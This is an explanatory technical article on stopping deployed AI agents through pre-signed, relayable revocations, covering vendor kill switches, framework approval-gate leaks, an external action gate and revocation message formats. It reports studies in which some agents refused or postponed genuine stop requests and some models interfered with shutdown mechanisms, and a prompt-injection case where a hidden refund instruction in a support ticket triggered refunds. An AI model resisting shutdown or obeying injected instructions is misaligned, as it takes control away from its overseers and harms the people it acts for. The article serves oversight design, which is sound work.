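# Pre-signed revocations and relayable kill switches for deployed AI agents

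## What a pre-signed revocation is and what it is meant to fix

A pre-signed revocation is a cancellation of an AI agent's authority that the agent's principal signs in advance and withholds until it is needed. The principal is the person or organisation that gives the agent its authority and may withdraw it. An agent is software built on a language model that acts on outside services with little supervision, doing tasks such as paying invoices, merging code or sending e-mail. A relying party is any service, such as a payment provider or code host, that checks the agent's authority before acting on its request. When the agent has to stop, a person or program holding the revocation publishes it. Anyone may then carry it to the relying parties, which check the principal's signature and refuse the agent's next request. The idea predates AI agents. Users of OpenPGP, a standard for encrypting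 and signing e-mail, have long prepared revocation certificates for keys they might lose.

People usually call such controls "kill switches", a term that has another meaning in politics. McEachran (2026) reports in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that reached the US Congress in July 2026, would require developers to slow down, suspend or switch off any AI system that threatened catastrophic harm. The bill is aimed at the companies that build models, whereas a revocation acts on one deployed agent and the model's developer need not take part.

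### What a deployed agent holds

A company might deploy an AI agent to buy supplies. The agent holds credentials, which are secret keys and tokens that identify it to services. It also has a delegation, a signed grant of limited authority, that lets it buy supplies for the company. It has passed part of that authority to two sub-agents, each with its own delegation. Together, the three agents make one payment of up to $200 every 10 seconds. Orders wait in a queue at the payment provider, and a scheduler retries those that fail.

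Switching off the agent's own process affects little of this. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that a sub-agent can carry on after its parent has changed the plan, a queued message can outlast the approval behind it, and a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. Long jobs add to the problem. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, notes that these jobs may outlast the agent's initial access tokens, so developers need a way to refresh the tokens. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) adds that timers, reservations and webhooks (addresses that a service calls when an event occurs) can also preserve or exercise an agent's authority without the agent.

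### The ordinary stop and its single operator

Okta, which makes software that manages logins and permissions for businesses, sells a product for registering agents and controlling what they can reach. Its support pages describe a kill switch that is a three-step manual procedure. An administrator disables the agent's record, then the application linked to it, then the authorization server, which issues the access tokens the agent presents to other services. The agent then cannot obtain new tokens, but those it already has keep working until they expire unless the administrator also revokes them. Policy violations and odd behaviour do not trigger the procedure automatically. Okta advises customers who want a near-real-time response to configure monitoring alerts and keep a manual runbook.

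Okta made a stronger claim in its marketing in March 2026, when it advertised that a feature called Universal Logout for AI Agents could "instantly revoke all access tokens". This may be compatible with the support page, since an administrator who also uses that feature is presumably doing the explicit revocation the page mentions, but someone has to know to do it.

Okta has since narrowed the gap with a Runtime Kill Switch, announced in the notes for its preview release of 2 December 2026 (Okta, 2026). It applies to agents that reach their tools through Okta's Agent Gateway, a proxy that checks each tool call. Once an administrator deactivates such an agent, the gateway refuses its requests, usually within seconds, and Okta confirms in its product help that this includes requests with unexpired tokens. Releasebot's *Okta Identity Engine Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a third-party log,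 listed the feature as generally available in preview, the environment that gets releases ahead of production. The gateway cannot block requests that take another route, deactivation does not change the agent's credentials, and a person still has to deactivate the agent.

MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, has a comparable product called Agent Kill Switch, which can stop one agent without stopping the others. MuleSoft explains the need for it with a hypothetical agent that goes wrong on a Saturday afternoon, on a platform where the only remedy is to tear down the runtime and every healthy agent in it. But according to MuleSoft's instructions, someone must first log in from an account with the right permissions, find the flagged agent on a security page, review its history and choose to quarantine it.

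The ordinary stop works if one authorised person is present, knows that something is wrong and can reach the console. If that person is asleep, or an outage or an attacker has locked them out, the result is a missed stop, meaning a halt that the principal wanted but did not get in time. Pre-signing helps when the authorised person is absent or locked out, because somebody else can act from somewhere else, but a person or a monitoring program still has to notice the problem.

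### Who authorises, who triggers, who relays, who enforces

A digital signature is a short piece of data that software computes from a message and a secret number called the private key. The signer gives out a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. The result of the check does not depend on when the signer signed the message or who delivered it.

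Every stop involves four jobs. Somebody authorises it, somebody triggers it, somebody relays it to the services concerned, and those services enforce it. In Okta's procedure, one administrator authorises and triggers the stop at the same time, and Okta's systems relay and enforce it. With a pre-signed revocation, somebody authorises the stop before any emergency. For example, on the day the purchasing agent goes live, the company's finance director signs a statement that the agent's delegation no longer holds and gives it to a trigger holder, such as an on-call engineer, an outside monitoring firm or a program that watches for strange payments. The trigger holder decides when to publish it. Relayers, who need no authority of their own, pass the published statement to the payment provider, which enforces it.

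A pre-signed revocation lets its holder revoke one delegation and do nothing else. A company could partly solve the same problem by giving more people administrator accounts, but an administrator can generally do much more than stop one agent, including switching it on again, and each new account is another one an attacker could steal.

Strangers can safely relay a revocation because it is signed. Schrock (2026), in *Portable Revocation Statements for Action-Bound Authorization Artifacts*, specifies a signed revocation for agents that a relying party can verify offline, with "no trust in the bearer". The relying party keeps a list of public keys that it accepted beforehand and never relies on a key merely because it came with the statement. The signature covers both the identifier of the grant and a digest (a short fingerprint) of the action it authorises, so nobody can take a genuine revocation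 of one grant and attach it to another. A hostile relayer can lose or hold back a statement, but cannot forge or edit one. Schrock notes that a valid signature does not prove that every relying party has seen the revocation, or that the signer was entitled to revoke that grant. Each relying party decides for itself who is entitled to revoke when it chooses whose keys to accept.

Letting any party relay a revocation is therefore very different from letting any party trigger one, and the difference depends on keeping the signed file secret until publication. Before then, anyone who gets a copy can halt the purchasing agent, through malice or a misdirected e-mail, and the company suffers a false stop, a halt it did not want. After publication, extra copies do no further damage because the stop has already happened, and the principal wants the file copied widely. So a company that leaves an unpublished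 revocation with a relayer to save time later has made that relayer a trigger holder, and one that posts it on a public page at deployment has made everyone a trigger holder.

### Pausing, cancelling, ending a process, revoking

People say "stop the agent" when they mean one of several quite different acts.

Pausing suspends the agent with the expectation that it will resume. Bhakti Pitre, a vice president at the software company ServiceNow, says that an agent that has merely stopped producing results may need only a pause and an investigation (Anthony, 2026, *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context*). But she says the company should shut down an agent that has permission to offer 10% discounts and starts giving 100% after an attacker slips instructions into its input. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction in an agent's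 records, with separate states for suspended and retired agents, so that an agent can be revoked without deleting the evidence of what it did.

Cancelling a task means asking whatever is running it to stop. The two main protocols for agents are the Model Context Protocol, which connects them to tools, and A2A, which connects them to one another. Zhu and Wang explain that cancellation is cooperative under both, so an acknowledgement shows that the other side accepted or attempted the change, but not whether work already under way can still take effect. Ending a process is more forceful but no more complete, since it shows only that one program on one machine has exited.

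Revoking an agent's authority works on the relying parties that accept its credentials. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on agents, connects this to the common law, where a principal ends an agency relationship by revocation. It also notes that revocation need not depend on the agent's cooperation, because it invalidates every credential derived from the revoked grant, including those of sub-agents. This is a major advantage when an agent is malfunctioning or under someone else's control. However, revocation withdraws a particular grant, and an agent may have more than one. *VERA* (2026) proposes that withdrawing a delegation should not affect any sub-agent that still has another valid source of authority.

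Revocation can also miss actions that are already scheduled. Suppose the purchasing agent has reserved funds and placed an order in the payment provider's queue. The company cancels the task and revokes the agent's token, and the process exits. If the provider's queue worker does not check the agent's authority again before capturing the money, the payment still goes through. In Zhu and Wang's tests of this pattern, an already scheduled action took effect in the two runs that relied on cancellation alone, and in a run that withdrew authority at its source without a block at the service carrying out the action. In two runs that combined withdrawal at the source with a block at the service, the service rejected the action. In the terms of AEGIS's draft specification *Revocation and Kill-Switch Semantics* (2026), the company needs revocation that prevents the next action, since it cannot undo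 the last one.

### How a relying party learns of a stop, and what the delay costs

A relying party can learn of a revocation by receiving a message. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a design in which a component holding the agent's keys subscribes to OpenID Shared Signals, a standard for passing security alerts between companies, and destroys the keys when the identity provider reports a revocation. This can be very quick, but the revocation has no effect if the message never arrives.

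A service can also look up an agent's revocation status. *Revocation Model*, from the small project Clawdentity, describes a signed list of revoked agents. Proxies in front of each service keep a copy and refresh it every 300 seconds by default, so a revoked agent can still get through between refreshes. Ratify, another small project, recommends that gateways refresh such lists every 60 seconds and accept copies up to 300 seconds old, or up to an hour old for robots and other devices that work offline. Refreshing more often increases network traffic and makes an outage at the list's publisher more disruptive.

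Alternatively, the agent's credentials can work only while fresh proof keeps arriving that the principal or parent agent still permits the work, and lapse when the proof stops. Engineers call this a dead-man switch. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes one such scheme, heartbeat-bound credentials, which limits how long an orphaned sub-agent can keep acting, provided that the scheme's assumptions about clocks and keys hold.

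The stop window is the quantity that matters for every route. It is the longest time between the decision to stop and the last action that a relying party still accepts. The principal's exposure is the stop window multiplied by the rate at which the agent acts. The purchasing agent and its sub-agents make one payment of at most $200 every 10 seconds, or at most $20 a second.

| Stop window | Payments still accepted | Maximum exposure |
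|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 4 | $800 |
| 5 minutes | 30 | $6,000 |
| 1 hour | 360 | $72,000 |

Clawdentity's default refresh interval corresponds to the five-minute row, and Ratify's offline limit corresponds to the last row. The figures are maximums if the agent's spending rate doesn't rise. An attacker who has taken over the agent and expects a stop might spend faster, unless the payment provider caps the rate. The figures also exclude whatever the agent spent before anyone decided to stop it.

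The window opens at the decision to stop the agent, so it includes the time people take to act on that decision. Suppose an engineer concludes at noon that the purchasing agent must stop, but the only administrator who can deactivate it returns at one o'clock. The agent can make 360 payments in that hour, however fast the gateway responds afterward. If the engineer had held a pre-signed revocation and published it at once, a payment provider with a five-minute refresh would have accepted 30. Pre-signing removes the hour of waiting for the administrator but does not shorten the five minutes, which depend entirely on how the provider checks for revocations.

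### What exists in December 2026

No publicly known agent system in use has all these features: a revocation that the principal signs in advance, trigger holders who can only trigger it, relaying by anyone, enforcement at each relying party, and an automatic stop when expected signals don't arrive. The commercial products, including Okta's and MuleSoft's, are manual stops that take effect inside one vendor's system, and ServiceNow's Pitre told Anthony's outlet that no single provider sees every layer an agent touches. Small projects such as Clawdentity and Ratify describe signed revocation lists for agents in their documentation. Heartbeat-bound credentials and the protocol by Zhu and Wang come from research papers.

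The standards are drafts. Global Token Revocation is a proposed way to ask a service to cancel all of a user's tokens at once. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, an October 2026 paper on agent gateways, lists it as a work in progress, last dated February. Schrock's revocation statement is also an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the body that standardises internet protocols. It has working verifiers in JavaScript, Python and Go, which agree on a suite of 19 test cases with real signatures. One team maintains all three, and Schrock does not claim that an independent implementation exists.

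## Choosing where the stop takes effect

Several pieces of software handle the purchasing agent's next payment before any money moves. An agent framework, the program that runs the agent's steps, sends the task and its history to a language model. In many companies that request goes through a model gateway, a proxy between agents and their models. The model returns an action, such as paying an invoice, and the framework runs the tool that carries it out. The tool presents a token from a credential issuer, such as Okta's authorization server, and the payment provider captures the money. The capture happens at the effect boundary, the point where an action takes effect outside the agent.

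A company can put a stop at any of these places. The choice determines what the stop requires from the agent and what it fails to block.

| Where the stop acts | What it needs from the agent | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | It must read the request, believe it and obey | Whatever the agent goes on to finish |
| Model gateway | It must have no other route to a model | Actions already chosen, queued or scheduled |
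| Credential issuer | It must need a fresh token | Requests with tokens that are still valid |
| Agent framework | Its tools must halt when the framework does | Actions on parallel branches or separate threads |
| Effect boundary | Nothing, if every action passes the check | Actions that took effect before the stop |

### Asking the agent to stop

The simplest way to stop an agent is to send it a message telling it to stop. This needs no special equipment, but it works only if the agent complies.

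In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents comply with requests to stop. They took recordings of agents partway through software tasks, inserted a stop request and classified the response. The agents could have the request's signature checked to tell the real operator from an impostor. Across 63,000 trials with seven models, the noncompliance rate was 0.8% on one benchmark, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. The highest rate was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on the second benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in all three settings.

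A valid signature did not guarantee that an agent would stop. In the developer sessions, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the agent had received confirmation that the request was genuine. Some of these agents gave unfinished work as their reason. In nearly a fifth of all non-compliant responses in the developer sessions, the agent agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing, so not all non-compliance was defiance.

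False stops are a problem here too, because an agent that can't check who is asking will either obey some false requests or fail to obey some genuine ones. In a separate test without signatures, Biyani and colleagues planted a stop request in files and query results that the agents read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 such requests. Qwen obeyed none, but without signatures it also failed to comply with 47.5% of the genuine requests on the same benchmark.

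These agents were doing ordinary jobs. The agents a company most needs to stop are those that an attacker has hijacked or that are pursuing some aim of their own, and they may well comply less often. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) reported that some models also interfered with the shutdown mechanism itself in tests, although *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of their results for twelve other models may be evidence that the behaviour is not widespread.

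### Cutting off the model or the credentials

On 3 November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike released a kill switch that works at the model gateway. *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it blocks an agent's access to its models, through either CrowdStrike's own gateway or a third-party gateway connected to the agent. The agent's code stays in place, and the model keeps running for everyone else. The software can detect what agents are doing, but a person must decide to cut one off and later to reinstate it (Subin, *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents*, CNBC, 2026).

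An agent cut off from its model cannot choose new actions, and it cannot prevent the cutoff as long as all its routes to a model run through a connected gateway. The purchasing agent's queued payments and scheduled retries would still go ahead, because they need no further decisions from a model. A sub-agent that used an unconnected gateway, or a model on its own machine, would keep buying. Anyone with a copy of the agent's tokens could also still use them.

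EconoTimes reports that CrowdStrike was still developing wider controls, which would cover endpoints (the laptops and servers on which agents run), cloud environments, identities, online business applications and browsers. CrowdStrike planned to add termination on endpoints soon but had given no date. Its marketing is broader. CrowdStrike (2026) advertises the power to "terminate rogue agents at the root", and Subin describes a tool designed to block agents from relaunching and to cut off their access to the customer company's network. A customer would be wise to plan around the narrower description.

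The position is a little odd, because in September CrowdStrike had called the endpoint "the control point for AI agent security". SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026) reported at the time that Falcon Guardian, the product that contains the kill switch, could already shut down agents on a company's machines that the security team had not approved. Shutting down unapproved agents is a different job from halting an approved agent that has gone wrong.

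A stop at the credential issuer also works without the agent's cooperation. An administrator or monitoring software can trigger it. CrowdStrike, for example, describes an identity service that revokes an agent's access when another CrowdStrike product detects misuse, though the announcement warns that it may cover unreleased features. Tokens issued before the stop may remain valid after it, a problem Okta's customers already face. If the purchasing agent's token has 15 minutes left and the payment provider does not check the token with the issuer, the agent and its sub-agents can make another 90 payments, worth up to $18,000. The issuer also cannot revoke credentials it never issued, such as a permanent key that an engineer pasted into the agent's settings.

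### Stopping inside the agent framework

Agent frameworks have their own stop controls, including commands to cancel a run, timeouts to end one that takes too long, and approval gates, which pause the agent before a sensitive action until a person approves or rejects it. An operator who clicks "reject" would reasonably assume that the action did not happen.

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested that assumption on six widely used open-source frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI's Agents SDK and CrewAI. Khan wrote the assumption down as a "barrier contract" with four clauses:

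1. While a run waits for approval, none of its gated actions takes effect.
2. A rejected action never takes effect.
3. When a run resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
4. Once the caller has seen a cancellation or timeout, no further action from that run takes effect.

An action takes effect here when the tool can no longer undo it on its own, for example when it hands an e-mail over for delivery. No framework formally promises the four clauses. Khan infers them from the names of the controls and from documentation, such as LangGraph's description of a feature that lets developers "pause graph execution at specific points". Khan therefore treats each failure as a mismatch between what operators would expect and what they get, and leaves the maintainers to judge whether it is a bug. None of the six frameworks satisfied the contract.

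The tests used no language model, so a failure could only come from the framework. Each was a tiny workflow of ordinary functions, in which a function "acted" by adding a line to a log. Khan decided beforehand what would count as a failure, then checked whether the line appeared before or after the pause, rejection or cancellation.

The most serious failure was what Khan calls the sibling leak. Frameworks run independent branches of a step at once to save time, but an approval gate suspends only its own branch. If another branch in the same step sends an e-mail, the e-mail goes out while the operator is still reading the approval request. All five frameworks with a pre-execution approval gate had this leak. The sixth, CrewAI, has no such gate because it asks for human feedback only after a tool has run. Responding faster would not help the operator, because the sibling action finishes before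 the framework returns control to any program that could deliver a decision.

Khan then ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph to find which actions still take effect while an approval gate pauses the workflow. All 577 actions that ran in parallel with the gate, in the same step, took effect during the pause. None of the 363 actions after the gate on its own path did, nor did any of the 331 actions on parallel branches scheduled for later steps. An approval gate placed directly before a payment therefore holds that payment, but an operator who thinks the pause covers the whole agent could miss actions that run in the same step as the gate.

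Cancelling a run was unreliable in all six frameworks. In the five that run on Python, a tool doing slow work on a separate thread could finish its action after the framework had reported the cancellation. Khan calls these actions cancellation orphans. LangGraph.js left orphans even without a separate thread, because JavaScript cannot interrupt this kind of pending work once it has started.

Timeout behavior varied more. Khan calls an action that lands after a reported timeout a "timeout zombie", and LangGraph, LangGraph.js and Microsoft Agent Framework all produced them. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in timeout for a whole run, so Khan set the deadline from the surrounding program. LlamaIndex Workflows produced none. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the late action had landed, which is little better. OpenAI's SDK did not allow a timeout on a tool it could not interrupt,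 a sensible restriction that the other frameworks could adopt.

Both versions of LangGraph repeat the interrupted step from its beginning when a run resumes, so an action that came before the approval request in that step happened twice. LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenAI's SDK avoid this by keeping a record of completed work. Temporal, a heavier workflow engine that Khan tested for comparison, also avoids it. However, a sibling action still took effect there while the workflow waited for approval, which does not contradict Temporal's documentation.

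### How often the leak happens

Khan tested whether real models trigger the leak by running four of them through LangGraph on three tasks that earlier tests had shown to be risky. A plan counted as risky if the model asked for a consequential action and a harmless lookup in the same turn. Khan's workflow then put the action on one branch and an approval pause on another. The action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's model.

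Every risky plan led to a leak, as the earlier tests predicted, so the 215 is a count of how often the models wrote such plans. It is not an estimate for deployed agents, because Khan chose the tasks to provoke risky plans and GPT-4o, which accounts for most of the leaks, dates from 2024.

The models behaved differently on more natural tasks. Khan recorded GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark built by other researchers, with tasks for shops and airlines. The models tended to look up several things at once and then make changes, or writes, one at a time. Khan examined 71 batches of tool calls that contained a consequential write, and none also contained a harmless lookup. The flaw is still in the framework, but a write that is alone in its step does not trigger it.

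This protection depends only on how the models usually behave. GPT-4o put two or more writes together in 9 of its 52 batches, though Claude never did. When Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that each required two separate changes, such as deploying software and announcing the release, it issued both at once in all 500 runs. An attacker can also cause this pattern. Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a customer's support ticket, and four models together produced the risky plan in 121 of 400 runs. The refund went through during the approval pause in all 121.

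There is less evidence from real use. Khan collected 13 public reports of related failures. Several describe work that was repeated after a resume or runs that continued after cancellation, but none describes an action that took effect while somebody was deciding whether to approve it. Such cases may be rare, or operators may not notice them.

### An external gate for every action

Khan's proposed repair, SoundGate, is a small program that runs outside the framework and checks every action before it happens. A tool submits the run's identity and a key that identifies the action, and proceeds only if the gate returns "release". The gate applies four rules, one for each clause of the contract. It holds an action that needs approval until somebody decides, and keeps refusing an action that somebody has rejected. It also refuses any action it has already released, and all further actions from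 a run after a cancellation.

The frameworks still have their faults, but these no longer affect actions that go through the gate. If an orphaned thread resumes after a cancellation and tries to make a payment, the gate blocks it. The agent's other branches keep working because a hold suspends one action rather than the whole run. In Khan's tests, the gate blocked every failure measured on the six frameworks, and none of the 1,200 live runs leaked when routed through it.

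The gate adds little delay. In 20 customer-service episodes from τ-bench, with a program approving each write immediately, the gate released all 20 writes and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each. The episodes took 30 to 40 seconds. This was a small trial, but the delay would have to be far longer to matter for a payment. Saving every decision to disk, so that refusals survive a crash, raises the delay to roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds.

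Reliability is a bigger concern than speed. A tool that cannot reach the gate must not act, so a gate failure causes a false stop for every agent behind it. Khan accepts this for irreversible actions. Running several copies of the gate reduces the risk. In one test with three copies, Khan killed the leader and another took over within 1.9 seconds. The new leader still refused an action that the first had already released. Khan's randomised tests and formal checks also found two faults in the gate's logic, one of which could have let it release the same action twice. Khan corrected both.

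### Whether an action can get around the gate

All these results depend on what security engineers call complete mediation, which means that every action must pass the gate before it reaches the outside world. If a developer connects nine tools to the gate and forgets the tenth, the tenth acts unchecked and nobody finds out. Khan treats complete mediation as a condition that each deployment has to meet, and tried several ways of meeting it. The stronger ones use the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls what each program can reach.

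| Method | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting each tool by hand | Every tool that a developer remembers | Forgotten tools |
| Scanning the source code | Direct calls to known tools | Calls that the program assembles as it runs, and code inside outside libraries |
| Isolated network containing only the gate | All network traffic from the tool | Shared files, local messages between programs, shared memory |
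| Kernel filter on network connections | Connections to any address except the gate's | The same local channels |
| Kernel filter on other system calls | Those local channels | Attacks on the kernel itself |

With the kernel methods, a tool the developer forgot to connect fails the first time it tries to act, so the developer sees an error instead of missing a leak. In Khan's test of the last method, the filter blocked all three local channels through which an unconnected tool could otherwise get out. The kernel methods Khan built work only on Linux.

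The assumption can still fail in practice. A tool that can contact only the gate cannot contact the payment provider, even after the gate has released the payment, so a real deployment would need another trusted program to make the outside call. Khan's confined tests avoided this problem because they recorded their actions locally. Someone also has to set up the isolation correctly. In November 2026, EconoTimes carried a report that a configuration error at Irregular, an AI evaluation company, had given models internet access during tests.

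More basically, the gate controls only the machines on which the company installs it. A thief who copies the purchasing agent's token and uses it from another computer bypasses the gate, as does a sub-agent that a contractor runs on its own servers.

### Refusing the action at the relying party

The payment provider is on the other side of the effect boundary, and every payment made through it has to reach it, whether the request comes from the agent, an orphaned thread, a contractor's sub-agent or a thief. If the provider checks for a revocation just before it captures the money, it can refuse the payment even if the model kept running after a request to stop, the framework let a call through or a developer forgot to connect a tool to the gate. A revocation that the relying party checks therefore works without the agent's cooperation.

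Checking for revocations at the relying party requires that party's cooperation, which can be hard to get. A company can install a gate on its own servers without asking anyone, but it cannot make a payment provider or code host check for revocations. For services that won't check, a gate on the company's side may be the best stop available, even though there are ways around it.

The relying party also has to keep or look up some record of revocations. Khan observes that a token with built-in limits can restrict what an action may be, but cannot determine whether that action may take effect now. Revoking the purchasing agent's signed delegation does not change the delegation itself, and its signature remains valid.

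The revocation check also has to run when a payment is captured, because otherwise a payment already in the provider's queue can still go through. Even then, the check covers only payments made through that provider. Confirming that the agent has no authority left elsewhere is a separate task.

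## Writing and signing the revocation

A payment provider that agrees to check for revocations needs a message it can verify on its own. The message must identify the grant being cancelled, who is cancelling it and when the cancellation takes effect, and it must carry a signature that a stranger could not forge. Schrock's Internet-Draft defines such a message for AI agents. The July 2026 version was still the latest in early December, and it expires on 28 January 2027 unless Schrock renews it. Schrock does not discuss signing in advance, so a company that wants a pre-signed revocation has to adapt the format, which is mostly easy except for the date.

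### The message, field by field

Suppose the purchasing agent goes live on 12 January 2027. That morning the finance director signs the agent's delegation and then its revocation. The revocation is a short file in JSON, a common text format for structured data.

| Field | Value for the purchasing agent | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Version | EP-REVOCATION-v1 | Fixes the rules for reading the message |
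| Target type | Delegation | Separates delegations from approval receipts and policy commits, the other types in the format |
| Target identifier | dlg-4471 | Picks out one delegation |
| Action digest | A 64-character fingerprint | Ties the message to what that delegation permits |
| Revoker | The name of the finance director's key | Shows the provider which stored key to use |
| Effective time | 12 January 2027, 09:00 UTC | Sets when the revocation begins to apply |
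| Reason | Blank | Explains the stop to human readers |
| Proof | The signature, its algorithm, the public key and the key's fingerprint | Lets the provider verify everything above |

The signature covers the first seven fields. Before signing, the director's software sorts them alphabetically and removes the spaces between them. The provider's software later does the same, so both work on identical bytes. A relying party must refuse a message with any extra field, even if the signature is valid, so comments must go in a separate document.

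*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, a companion draft (Schrock, 2026), uses a $2.4 million wire transfer to show how to compute an action digest. The software lists the action type, system involved, amount, currency, recipient's account, agent, applicable policy and request time. It puts the list in a standard order and computes the digest with SHA-256, a standard hash function. Changing the amount by one cent produces a completely different digest.

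That example covers a single transfer, but the purchasing agent's delegation allows many payments. Schrock leaves each delegation format to define its own digest, so the company and the payment provider must agree on one. A sensible choice would be a digest of the delegation's terms, which allow only office supplies and at most $200 per payment.

The revocation needs the delegation's digest as well as its identifier, because an identifier can be reused. Suppose the company revokes dlg-4471 in March and its software later gives that identifier to a new delegation with different terms. If the revocation contained only the identifier, anyone with a copy of the March message could use it to stop the new delegation. The digest prevents this because the new terms produce a different digest. If the company re-encodes the original delegation without changing its identifier or digest, the revocation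 still works.

This precision can also cause a stop to fail. If an engineer raises the limit from $200 to $500 under the same identifier and nobody signs a new revocation, the January message no longer matches, and the trigger holder may not find out until an emergency.

### What the payment provider checks

The provider first works out the type, identifier and digest from the delegation that the agent has presented, then compares them with those in the revocation. It must not take these values from the revocation, since that is the message it is testing. The provider accepts the revocation only if it passes all nine checks that Schrock specifies.

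| What an attacker might try | What the provider checks |
|---|---|
| Signing a revocation with a key of their own | It already holds the revoker's key; the key's full fingerprint matches |
| Forging a signature, or editing a signed message | The signature is valid under the stored key; it matches the fields as they now stand |
| Attaching a genuine revocation to a different grant | The type, identifier and digest all match the delegation |
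| Leaving out the effective time, or using a revocation early | The message has a properly formed effective time; that time has arrived |
| Adding content, or using a format with different rules | The version is correct; no field is missing or extra |

Anyone can generate a pair of keys and sign a statement that dlg-4471 is no longer in force, and the signature will be valid under that person's own key. The company therefore has to give the provider the director's public key beforehand, perhaps when it opens its account. Security engineers call this pinning a key. The provider refuses the message if the key inside it differs from the pinned one.

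Pinning can still fail if the provider does not track which keys may revoke which grants. If a provider accepted any customer's key for any grant, one customer could halt a competitor's agent with a properly signed message. A payment provider with thousands of customers would therefore need to record which keys may revoke each delegation.

Schrock describes the checks as "fail-closed", meaning that any defect leads to a refusal. Refusal is usually the safe choice in security because it denies someone access, but here the provider is refusing to stop the agent, which keeps spending. One wrong character in the identifier, or an impossible effective time such as 30 February, makes the revocation useless. The rule protects the company against false stops, but some genuine ones will fail.

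The company can reduce that drawback by testing the file on the day the director signs it. The checks need no network connection, so an engineer can run them against the company's own copies of the delegation and the public key. Sending the file to the provider for testing would be a mistake because it would make the provider a trigger holder.

### OpenPGP's revocation certificates

People have signed revocations in advance for at least 25 years. In its guide to Red Hat Linux 7.2, a system released in 2001, Red Hat told users to create a revocation certificate as soon as they had created an OpenPGP key pair. The guide explained that creating the certificate left the new key valid but let the user revoke it later, after forgetting a passphrase or losing a hard drive.

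The owner makes the revocation this early because the key being revoked normally has to sign it, so an owner who has lost the key can no longer make one. *OpenPGP Certificate Grammar* (Gallagher and Gillmor, 2026) calls a certificate that the owner has made but not published an "escrowed" revocation certificate. The owner makes it when creating the key, may encrypt it for a few trusted people, and stores it where the owner or one of them can reach it. If the owner gives a trusted person a usable copy straight away, that person can revoke the key at any time, so the two should agree beforehand on what signal justifies doing so. An owner who loses the key and has no stored certificate has to warn correspondents some other way.

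The purchasing agent's case differs slightly because the finance director's key revokes a delegation, not itself. If the director is awake and still has the key, a fresh revocation with a true date and reason is better than the January one. GnuPG, a widely used OpenPGP program, gives similar advice in the revocation file it generates, which it describes as "a kind of 'kill switch'". A copy reproduced by Code Maven shows that GnuPG also guards against false stops by putting a colon before the certificate's opening line. The user has to delete the colon before the file will work.

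Nobody can withdraw an OpenPGP revocation after publishing it. It has no expiry date, and programs must ignore any that somebody adds. Owners who want to suspend a key can instead give the key itself an expiry date and extend it later. Schrock's revocations are permanent too, and a relying party must not reject one for being old. Under either set of rules, a company cannot cancel the revocation after a false stop and has to issue new authority. It needs some other control if it only wants to pause the agent.

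The practice is old, but these OpenPGP rules are not fully settled. Gallagher and Gillmor published their draft as individuals in June 2026, and it is due to expire on 6 December 2026. Much of its material on revocation comes from an earlier draft, *Revocation in OpenPGP* (Gillmor and Gallagher, 2025), which expired in September 2025. Both drafts would amend the published standard, *RFC 9580*, by Wouters, Huigens and colleagues. The newer draft's open questions still include when escrowed revocation works and when it is inappropriate.

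### Why the reason should stay blank

In OpenPGP, the reason given for a revocation determines whether programs still accept earlier signatures made with the key. If the reason is "superseded" or "retired", the revocation is soft, and programs keep accepting signatures dated before it. Any other reason makes it hard, and programs reject every signature ever made with the key. Rejecting them all makes sense after a theft, because the thief can backdate forged signatures.

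An owner who signs a revocation in advance cannot know why it will be needed, so Gallagher and Gillmor recommend omitting the reason or entering "none". However, software conservatively treats an unspecified reason much like a compromised key, according to man.cx's *sq key revoke(1)*, the manual page for a command in Sequoia, another OpenPGP program. An escrowed certificate without a reason is therefore a hard revocation, which is appropriate for a lost or stolen key but may be excessive for an agent with a minor fault, such as over-ordering furniture.

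In Schrock's format, the reason is a note for human readers and doesn't affect the checks. The finance director should still leave it blank. If the director writes "key compromise suspected" in January and an engineer stops the agent in June for overspending, the company will have published a false signed statement that nobody can correct without breaking the signature. The engineer can give the real reason in a separate signed note.

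### A message signed in January and released in June

The effective time is a harder problem, because the director cannot know it in January and Schrock does not allow it to be left blank. The engineer cannot fill it in later, since the signature covers it. Suppose the engineer publishes the message on 15 June. The result depends on the date the director chose and on whose rules the relying party follows. The OpenPGP rows below assume that the agent signs its orders with its own key and that the company revokes that key.

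| Rules and date on the message | New requests after release | Actions between 12 January and 15 June |
|---|---|---|
| Schrock, dated 12 January | Blocked at once | Not undone, but the date makes them look unauthorised |
| Schrock, dated 1 July | Allowed until 1 July | Remain authorised |
| OpenPGP hard, either date | Blocked at once | Signatures no longer valid |
| OpenPGP soft, dated 12 January | Blocked at once | Signatures no longer valid |
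| OpenPGP soft, dated 1 July | Allowed until 1 July | Signatures remain valid |

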